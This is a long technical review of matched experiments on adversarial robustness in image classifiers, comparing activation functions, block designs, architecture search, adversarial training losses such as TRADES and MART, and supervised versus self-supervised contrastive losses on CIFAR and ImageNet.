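$$f(x)=\tfrac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}} .$$

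With α = 10, the derivative rises from 0.27 at −0.1 to 0.73 at 0.1, where ReLU's goes from 0 to 1.

Xie's team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs against a single-step attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. In one experiment, they kept ReLU for computing the network's output and used the derivative of a smooth approximation only to compute gradients during training.

| Smooth derivative used for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
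|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Perturbing images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks use ReLU at test time, so the 3.9-point gain must come from better training. Using softplus throughout raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7%, and SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, raised it to 42.3%.

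Unlike ReLU, these functions also respond to negative inputs, which might have caused the improvement. Xie's team therefore designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, whose derivative is continuous only when its parameter α is 1. Raising α to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points with ELU, but by only 0.5 points with CELU, a version that stays smooth for every α. These controls are good evidence that smoothness matters under this recipe.

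A different training recipe can recover much of the same gain without replacing ReLU. Xie's team gained only 0.6 points by training the ReLU network with a second attack step, and lost 1.8 points by training it for twice as many epochs. However, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists a ReLU ResNet-50 from another group with 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 8.5 points above the ReLU network that Bai's team trained and only 0.55 points below their GELU version. Bai's team may therefore have found a large benefit from GELU because their recipe suits ReLU badly.

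Results from replacing ReLU on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Xie's team trained a ResNet-18 against a single-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. GELU raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points and softplus by 2.3, but SiLU and ELU lowered it. SiLU and ELU also raised error on the training images, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively, which suggests that the network had trouble learning under this recipe. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU improved robust accuracy, by 0.8 points with CIFAR-10 alone and 1.13 with extra unlabelled images. The ranking of the other activations changed with the extra images.

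Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022, presented at CVPR 2023) compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU, using a weight decay suited to each. The smooth functions mostly did no better than ReLU under basic adversarial training, but they brought meaningful gains under a more advanced training method, especially SiLU. The study also found that smooth activations work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation.

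The benefit of SiLU over ReLU also depends on depth. In Xie's experiments, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4% with ReLU and from 42.3% to 46.0% with SiLU. Switching from ReLU to SiLU therefore added 9.3 points in the smaller network and 6.6 in the larger one, an interaction of −2.7 points.

### Block design at a fixed number of parameters

Peng's team kept most variants of ResNet-50 near its original 26 million parameters to separate the effect of each component from that of network size. They trained over 150 networks on ImageNet, using fast adversarial training with a single attack step and 15 epochs. The table shows some results under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

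| Change to ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.43% | |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 34.07% | +3.64 |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 33.33% | +2.90 |
| Second of the stem's two reductions in resolution moved to the first stage | 33.08% | +2.65 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 33.12% | +2.69 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 32.64% | +2.21 |
| First batch normalisation in each block removed | 31.61% | +1.18 |
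| Filters with gaps between their inputs (dilation 2) | 28.38% | −2.05 |

Squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each feature channel by a factor that depends on the whole image, added about 2 million parameters in this test. Using 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 gave the best result, 34.67%, but tripled the parameters to 76 million, so the gain cannot be attributed to filter size alone.

With 50,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, although repeated training runs might differ by more. The best depth pattern also has a very short last stage, which supports Huang's finding on a larger dataset. Earlier architecture searches suggested that dense connections between blocks help, but the best version in Peng's tests added only 0.3 points.

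Changes that improve robustness individually may help much less when combined. Three changes to layer widths added 0.83, 1.66 and 1.61 points separately (4.10 in total), but only 0.61 points together. Peng's team therefore built their final network step by step, keeping only changes that still helped. The smallest version, RobArch-S, reached 44.14% under AutoAttack after longer adversarial training, against 34.96% for a ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters and the same training settings. This 9.18-point difference is strong evidence that block design matters for a given loss and training recipe, though it comes from all the changes combined.

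Using the fast training recipe weakens the search for components. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T were not robust at all when Peng's team trained them this way, although related networks top the ImageNet leaderboard when trained differently. A component that needs a different optimiser or learning rate could fail in the same way and be left out of the final design.

The effect of a component also depends on the attack. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, with the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs. AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 28.02% to 45.81%, and a convolutional PreActResNet had the highest. When images counted as correct only if they survived ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the transformer PVTv2 had the highest accuracy, at 33.54%,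 and PreActResNet fell to 15.11%. The networks had between 0.68 and 55.85 million parameters, so these rankings don't isolate the effect of design.

Changing only the patch size of PVTv2 gives a better-controlled comparison:

| Patch size | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD, ℓ1 40 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.18% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| 2 | 44.04% | 39.63% | 31.16% |
| 1 | 46.58% | 24.76% | 21.10% |

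Smaller patches raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points against attacks in the norm used for training but lowered it by 21.4 points against ℓ1 attacks. They also require more computation because the network has more patches to process.

Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers generalise better to other norms because attention layers have more weights close to zero. Their test only modestly supports this idea. A penalty that pushed a ResNet's weights towards zero raised its accuracy under all attacks by about 2 points, while PVTv2 was 19 points ahead.

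### Standard training and adversarial training

The experiments above measured robustness after adversarial training. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 architectures on ImageNet after standard training. All trained for 100 epochs with the same augmentation, but the convolutional networks used SGD and the transformers used AdamW.

Architecture made a clear difference at tiny budgets. A WideResNet-101-2 and a RepVGG-B3, another convolutional network, had nearly the same size and clean accuracy, but PGD at 0.5/255 failed on 36.6% of images for the WideResNet and 23.7% for the RepVGG. At larger budgets, little robustness remained to compare. ViT-B/16's worst-case robustness over several attacks was 22.3% at the smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones (2/255 for ℓ∞) and zero at the largest (8/255).

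Some design choices had opposite effects in the two settings:

| Change | After standard training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger input images | Less robust (Tang and colleagues) | More robust (Xie and colleagues) |
| Larger EfficientNet | Less robust to ℓ∞ attacks (Tang and colleagues) | More robust (Xie and colleagues) |
| Deeper last stage | More robust (Tang and colleagues) | Less robust (Huang and colleagues) |

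Larger EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, also take larger images, so the first two rows partly describe the same effect. After adversarial training with SiLU, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 37.6% for the smallest, B0, to 57.0% for B7. Enlarging the images from 224 to 380 pixels also raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 42.3% to 44.1%. This agrees with what Simon-Gabriel's team found, that adversarial training can remove the penalty for larger inputs.

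The evidence on the last stage is less direct. Tang and colleagues used ImageNet and sampled their networks from supernets, which are large networks that contain many smaller ones, while Huang's team trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10. But Peng's team also found that a short last stage worked best on ImageNet after adversarial training, so the difference in datasets probably isn't the whole explanation.

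Larger networks were more robust after standard training in most families that Tang's team tested, including ResNets, and they are often more robust after adversarial training too. This agreement on size doesn't justify using results from standard training to choose between detailed designs.

### Architecture search

An architecture search automatically tries many networks and keeps those with the best scores. Adversarial training adds a lot of computation to each trial, so searching with standard training and adding adversarial training only at the end saves compute. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) also argue in *NERO-Net* that adversarial training during the search hides how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness.

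Valentim and colleagues ran their search five times, for 100 generations each. In each generation, they created four networks by making small changes to the best one so far. The search started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier search, and scored candidates on clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack. They chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving no basis for choosing between them.

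They then trained the winner and NSGA-Net ten times each on CIFAR-10, first with standard training and then with adversarial training. The next table gives average accuracy over all test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The paper gives most results as shares of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, so some figures here are converted from those shares.

| Training and attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
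|---|---|---|
| Standard, FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Standard, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

NERO-Net led by almost 7 points in the setting used for the search but trailed by 6 after adversarial training. With standard training, both networks had almost no ℓ∞ robustness to PGD at this budget, which suggests that the ranking reversed because the search had selected for resistance to a single gradient step. That resistance can come from a loss surface that curves sharply near the image, and an attack with more steps can follow the curve.

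If $R_{\text{std}}(a)$ and $R_{\text{adv}}(a)$ are the robust accuracies of architecture $a$ after the two kinds of training, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(a)=R_{\text{std}}(a)+G(a),$$

where $G(a)$ is the gain from adversarial training. When $R_{\text{std}}$ is close to zero for every candidate, the final ranking depends almost entirely on $G$, which a search with standard training never measures.

Network size confounds this comparison. NERO-Net has 26.72 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.37 million, and Valentim's team suspect that the shared adversarial training recipe suits the smaller network better. The reversal also depends on the norm. Under the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained NERO-Net scored about 60%, against 52% for NSGA-Net. A different recipe might restore NERO-Net's lead for ℓ∞ too, but testing that would require another round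 of adversarial training.

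## Matched comparisons of adversarial training losses

Other experiments keep the network fixed and change the loss in adversarial training. The best-studied alternative loss is TRADES, which was almost ten points ahead of plain adversarial training in its first results. Most of that lead came from stopping training at the right time. In better-matched experiments, the loss itself added one or two points.

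### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The network computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign, so it is right when $f(x)y>0$. The split uses three error rates:

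$$\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}=\Pr[f(x)y\le0],$$
$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr[f(x')y\le0\ \text{for some}\ x'\ \text{within}\ \varepsilon\ \text{of}\ x],$$
$$\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}=\Pr[f(x)y>0\ \text{and}\ f(x)f(x')\le0\ \text{for some}\ x'\ \text{within}\ \varepsilon\ \text{of}\ x].$$

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted perturbation can move across the decision boundary.

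Every image in the robust error belongs to exactly one of the other two groups. If the network gets the unaltered image wrong, the image counts as a natural error. If it gets the unaltered image right, $f(x)$ has the same sign as $y$. Some permitted $x'$ still has $f(x')y\le0$, so $f(x)f(x')\le0$ and the image counts as a boundary error. Therefore

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

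The same argument works for ten classes. Zhang's team compared a TRADES network with the one from Mądry's group on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, and their accuracies give this split:

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

The TRADES network made 2.4 points more natural errors but 12.0 points fewer boundary errors, a net gain of 9.6 points.

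Reducing either natural or robust error can increase the other. In an example from the same paper, two classes alternate along a line in stretches of width ε. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%. One that always predicts the same class has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute $\phi$, such as the hinge function $\max(1-\alpha,0)$, that is large when its argument $\alpha$ is negative. TRADES minimises

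$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi(f(x)y)+\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where the first term stands for natural error, the second for boundary error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Zhang's team proved that a closely related expression is an upper bound on robust error, measured from the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. Their version for more than two classes replaces $\phi$ with cross-entropy, a step they call heuristic. Whether TRADES trains more robust image classifiers than plain adversarial training is therefore a question for experiments.

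### The TRADES and MART losses

Let $p(x)$ be the list of class probabilities that the network gives image $x$. The usual form of TRADES is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. This term penalises any change that a perturbation causes in the network's output, whether or not the original prediction was right. It doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

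The weight $\beta=1/\lambda$ is usually 6 on CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026) still uses that value. When Zhang's team raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. A comparison at a single $\beta$ therefore partly reflects how much clean accuracy the researchers were willing to give up.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained a small network adversarially and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any perturbation, plus an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, treating one group differently each time. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly lowered robust accuracy, while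 leaving the other group unperturbed hardly affected it. Using a one-step attack instead of a ten-step one on the misclassified images made little difference, but adding a KL term to the loss on those images helped considerably.

MART therefore gives the KL term more weight on images that the network finds difficult:

$$L_{\text{MART}}=-\log p_y(\hat x)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(\hat x)\Big)+\beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big).$$

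Here $\hat x$ is the perturbed image. The first term is the cross-entropy loss used in plain adversarial training. The second term grows when the network gives one wrong class a high probability. In the third, the factor $1-p_y(x)$ is close to 0 for images that the network confidently gets right and close to 1 for those it gets badly wrong. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the usual weight as 6, the same as for TRADES.

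### One image under three losses

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the invented probabilities below, and an attacker can choose only between perturbations A and B.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cross-entropy | KL from unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Perturbation A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Perturbation B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.362 |

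The attack in plain adversarial training maximizes cross-entropy, so it selects A, and the loss is 0.916. The TRADES attack maximizes KL divergence, so it selects B, and the loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.362 = 2.53. The MART attack also maximizes cross-entropy, so it selects A, and the loss is 0.916 + 0.693 + 6 × 0.30 × 0.208 = 1.98.

Perturbation A changes the network's top prediction to "dog", but B leaves it as "cat". The TRADES attack selects B because B changes the probabilities more, even though it doesn't cause an error.

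Changing the "loss" can thus change both the objective that trains the weights and the objective that generates the perturbations. Switching from plain adversarial training to MART changes only the training objective, while switching to TRADES changes both. TRADES also needs a different starting point for its attack, because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unaltered image and so has zero gradient there. The attack therefore first adds a little random noise.

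Even when training methods share a recipe, their attacks usually still maximise different losses. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), the compared methods use the same optimiser, weight decay and ten-step PGD attack, except that the attack in TRADES maximises the KL term in its own loss.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The 9.6-point lead of TRADES partly reflects when each group stopped training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry's plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

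They also ran the public TRADES code for longer than its designers had, and found the same decline:

| Loss | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

Robust accuracy was 8.2 points higher at the best checkpoint than at the final one with the plain loss, and 6.5 points higher with TRADES. At either checkpoint, the two losses differed by less than one point, with TRADES ahead at the final checkpoint and behind at the best. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final plain one would give a gap of 7.3 points.

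With the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice et al. describe both networks as WRN-28-10, but Zhang et al. list the TRADES network as WRN-34-10, so the plain network may have been smaller.

Choosing the checkpoint on the test images made little difference here. When Rice's team used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, a PreActResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

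Robust overfitting also occurred on other datasets and was worst on ImageNet, where continuing to train a released ResNet lowered robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation reduced the decline, but none alone clearly worked better than early stopping.

Rice's team concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. But they measured this with PGD, which could be too weak an attack to reveal a difference of one or two points between losses.

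### Plain training, TRADES and MART with one recipe

Later in 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested the conclusion with stronger attacks in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss using the same recipe, and chose checkpoints on separate validation images. Their final test combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with another strong attack. They ran the comparison with CIFAR-10 alone and again with 500,000 extra images that a separate classifier had labelled.

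| Loss | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES gained 1.11 points without the extra images and 1.04 with them. MART gained about as much as TRADES without the extra images but nothing with them. Gowal's team therefore disagreed with Rice's, finding that TRADES was better even when both losses had early stopping. Pang and colleagues likewise found TRADES 1.64 points ahead under AutoAttack when they retrained a WRN-34-10 with each loss, using the same weight decay.

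The gain is larger than the usual variation between training runs. Ten plain runs on CIFAR-10 alone had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The comparison slightly favours the newer losses, though, because the plain figure is the average of those ten runs, while each of the others comes from whichever of two runs did better on the validation images.

Other changes brought similar gains without a new loss. On CIFAR-10 alone, plain training with a perturbation budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 reached 51.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as TRADES, and had 0.9 points higher clean accuracy than TRADES. With the extra images, the larger budget closed only about a third of the gap to TRADES. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights at test time instead of the final weights, added 1.41 points to plain training.

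### Separating the two objectives

Gowal's team also trained the four combinations needed to separate the training objective from the attack objective. This table gives robust accuracy with CIFAR-10 alone:

| Objective that trains the weights | Attack raises cross-entropy | Attack raises KL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 50.80% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | 52.76% | 51.91% |

Plain adversarial training is the top left cell, and standard TRADES is the bottom right. The 1.11 points between them combine a gain and a loss:

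$$51.91-50.80=\underbrace{(52.76-50.80)}_{\text{training objective: }+1.96}+\underbrace{(51.91-52.76)}_{\text{attack objective: }-0.85}.$$

The usual comparison therefore understates how much the TRADES training objective helps on this network, because the attack that comes with it is worse than the ordinary one. The KL attack hurt plain training more, with a drop of 2.27 points, so the interaction is 1.42 points. Plain training with the KL attack also had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 88.21%. This fits the example above, since an attack that often leaves the prediction correct gives the network easier images to learn from.

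The extra unlabelled images changed the result:

| Objective that trains the weights | Attack raises cross-entropy | Attack raises KL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 58.41% | 56.89% |
| TRADES | 58.98% | 59.45% |

The KL attack still hurt plain training by 1.52 points, but standard TRADES was now the best combination. Its 0.47-point lead over TRADES with the cross-entropy attack could be chance, so the choice of attack seems to matter little for TRADES when there is plenty of data. Gowal's team also tried attacking the margin between class scores, which led to gradient masking, especially with the plain training objective.

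### Components of a margin loss

Some losses have many parts, and comparing two complete losses doesn't show which parts matter. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) separately studied the parts of two losses designed to move images away from the decision boundary. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against adversarial perturbations of size 8/255.

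The simpler loss, by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), estimates an image's distance from the boundary as

$$R(x)=\frac{z_y-z_{y'}}{\|\nabla_xz_y-\nabla_xz_{y'}\|_1},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{y'}$ that of the strongest wrong class. The numerator is the lead of the correct class, and the denominator is how fast an ℓ∞ perturbation can reduce it. Training adds a penalty of $\max(0,\gamma-R)$ to the cross-entropy, so images closer than $\gamma$ to the boundary raise the loss.

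The more complex method, DyART (Xu and colleagues, 2023), changes five things:

- It begins with a period of standard training, called burn-in.
- It uses an exponential penalty, which puts more weight on the images closest to the boundary.
- It measures the distance with FAB, AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful perturbation.
- It replaces the exact boundary with a smoother "soft" one that is cheaper to compute.
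- It calculates more accurately how the distance changes with the network's weights.

Brooks and colleagues added several of these to the simple loss. For each version, the table gives the model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD (APGD-CE).

| Loss | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
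| with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| with FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| with FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The simple loss with two additions beats DyART by almost 16 points under APGD-CE alone, but it has practically no robustness under AutoAttack, where DyART loses only 0.28 points.

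The gradient of the simple loss may explain the difference, because it treats the denominator of $R$ as a constant to save computation. Doubling every logit doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the distance stays the same, but this gradient can still push the logits up. Training can therefore produce large logits, which weaken a cross-entropy attack without moving the boundary.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty improve robustness, that a more accurate distance need not help, and that an accurate gradient of the distance helps greatly. The AutoAttack results don't support the claims about burn-in and the penalty, because neither raised robust accuracy above 0.13%. The claim about the gradient is more plausible, but it is inferred by elimination, since no version added the accurate gradient by itself and DyART differs from every other version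 in at least two further components. Training DyART with only its gradient calculation replaced would test the claim directly.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies more often retrain every method and repeat each run. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods for fast adversarial training, most of which use a single attack step and try to make up for it with a better starting point or an extra loss term. On CIFAR-10, every method trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and no extra data. These are some of the AutoAttack results, with standard deviations over three runs:

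| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| NuAT (penalises inconsistent outputs) | 50.10 ± 0.18% |
| GAT (adds guided perturbations and a penalty) | 49.15 ± 0.15% |
| GradAlign (penalises misaligned gradients) | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| Multi-step PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| ELLE (penalises curvature of the loss) | 32.46 ± 25.27% |

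Pan and Yao say that good single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, NuAT is 5.8 points ahead of PGD without weight averaging but 0.4 points behind PGD with it, so which method is better depends on the PGD baseline. NuAT trains in less than half the time PGD takes. ELLE's very large standard deviation suggests that at least one of its three runs lost nearly all its robustness, a failure that could easily be missed with a single run.

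*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares TRADES with a loss derived from a theory of when minimising a substitute loss also reduces classification errors. The paper uses the networks and training procedure of Gowal's team and averages results over three runs. In every setting, the new loss outperformed TRADES by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack and at least 1.36 points under 40-step PGD.

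A weaker attack such as PGD can exaggerate differences between losses, and it affects some losses more than others. In one setting in *Robust Alignment* (2026), MART's accuracy, averaged over three runs, is 53.61% under ten-step PGD and 46.70% under AutoAttack. MART's lead over another loss under PGD could therefore disappear under AutoAttack.

In the matched comparisons of complete losses on CIFAR-10, replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES typically adds one to two points of accuracy under strong attacks, and a newer loss may add about half a point more. Confirming gains this small requires repeated runs. If both losses vary between runs as much as plain training did for Gowal's team, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so a gain of 0.6 could easily be luck. Averaging three runs of each loss reduces the standard deviation to about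 0.19, which makes the same gain much more convincing.

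## Matched comparisons of supervised and self-supervised losses

The losses compared so far train networks on adversarial images. In experiments without adversarial training images, the loss used to train the encoder affected robustness at very small perturbation budgets, and in the best-matched runs an encoder trained without labels was the most vulnerable. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the choice of loss made no difference because every such network scored zero.

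### Contrastive losses

Self-supervised learning gives the encoder a task that needs no labels, such as matching altered copies of the same image, and researchers add a classification head afterwards. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the contrastive loss in two versions. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ randomly augmented copies, and the encoder and projection head turn copy $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1. The self-supervised loss for copy $i$, called the anchor, is

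$$L_i^{\text{self}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

Here $j(i)$ is the anchor's partner, the other copy of the same image, $A(i)$ contains every copy except the anchor, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The product $z_i\cdot z_a$ is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The loss is a cross-entropy for picking the partner out of $2N-1$ candidates. It falls when the anchor moves towards its partner or away from the other $2N-2$ copies, which are called negatives.

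The supervised version uses labels to give the anchor more partners:

$$L_i^{\text{sup}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ contains all other copies in the anchor's class.

Without labels, some negatives belong to the same class as the anchor. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) attributes these false negatives to the random choice of negatives. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the negatives are false.

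Suppose a batch contains two cat images and a truck image, the temperature is 0.5, and the anchor is a copy of the first cat image. The two hypothetical encoders below differ only in where they place the second cat image.

| Encoder | Similarity to partner | To second cat | To truck | Self-supervised loss | Supervised contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
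| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.66 |

Encoder B, which treats the second cat like a truck, has the lower self-supervised loss and the higher supervised one.

### Three losses on one encoder

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, trained ResNet-50 networks with cross-entropy and with both contrastive losses. Every network trained for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentation, though the cross-entropy runs used weaker colour changes. The results are averages over five runs.

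| Dataset and loss | Clean | FGSM, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 18.4% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 14.3% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
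| CIFAR-100, self-supervised contrastive | 68.9% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 8.7% |

The self-supervised loss scored lowest in every column on both datasets. Under AutoAttack, supervised contrastive training scored 5.7 points higher than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-100, so the contrastive form by itself had no consistent effect.

The two contrastive losses give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in which image copies count as positives. Using labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 10.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. If false negatives (images of the same class treated as negatives) reduce robustness, the gap should be smaller on CIFAR-100, where only about one negative in a hundred is false. But the datasets differ in difficulty, and all the CIFAR-100 figures are lower, which could also explain the smaller gap.

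Gupta's team judged robustness mainly by the relative drop,

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}},$$

which is 85% for the self-supervised network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. This adjusts for differences in clean accuracy, but it can reverse a ranking. In their ImageNet tests, PGD at 0.25/255 lowered a supervised transformer from 81.07% to 59.57% and a self-supervised one from 77.99% to 57.95%. The supervised network classified more images correctly under attack, yet its relative drop was larger, at 26.5% against 25.7%. A poor classifier can have a small relative drop simply because it has little accuracy to lose.

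### From uniform features to vulnerability

Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-supervised contrastive learning to false negatives, which spread the images evenly over the feature space. They argue that this leaves the classes poorly separated, which makes adversarial examples easier to find.

The first step has a mathematical basis in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). As the number of negatives grows, the self-supervised loss, minus the logarithm of that number, approaches

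$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[z\cdot z^+\big]+\mathbb E_z\Big[\log\mathbb E_{z^-}\,e^{z\cdot z^-/\tau}\Big],$$

where $z^+$ is the partner and $z^-$ a random negative. The first term rewards alignment, meaning that copies of one image have similar features. The second rewards uniformity: it is smallest when the features cover the sphere of unit vectors evenly. In supervised training, images of one class attract one another, so only the classes spread out.

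Gupta's team tested the role of false negatives by removing likely ones. During training, they stopped using an image as a negative if its similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.99 to 0.7 as the features improved. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to the supervised contrastive network. This is their best evidence because it comes from changing the suspected cause. But two earlier methods for handling false negatives reached only 14.7% and 15.1%, although they raised clean accuracy more. Either those methods missed many false negatives or something else also matters.

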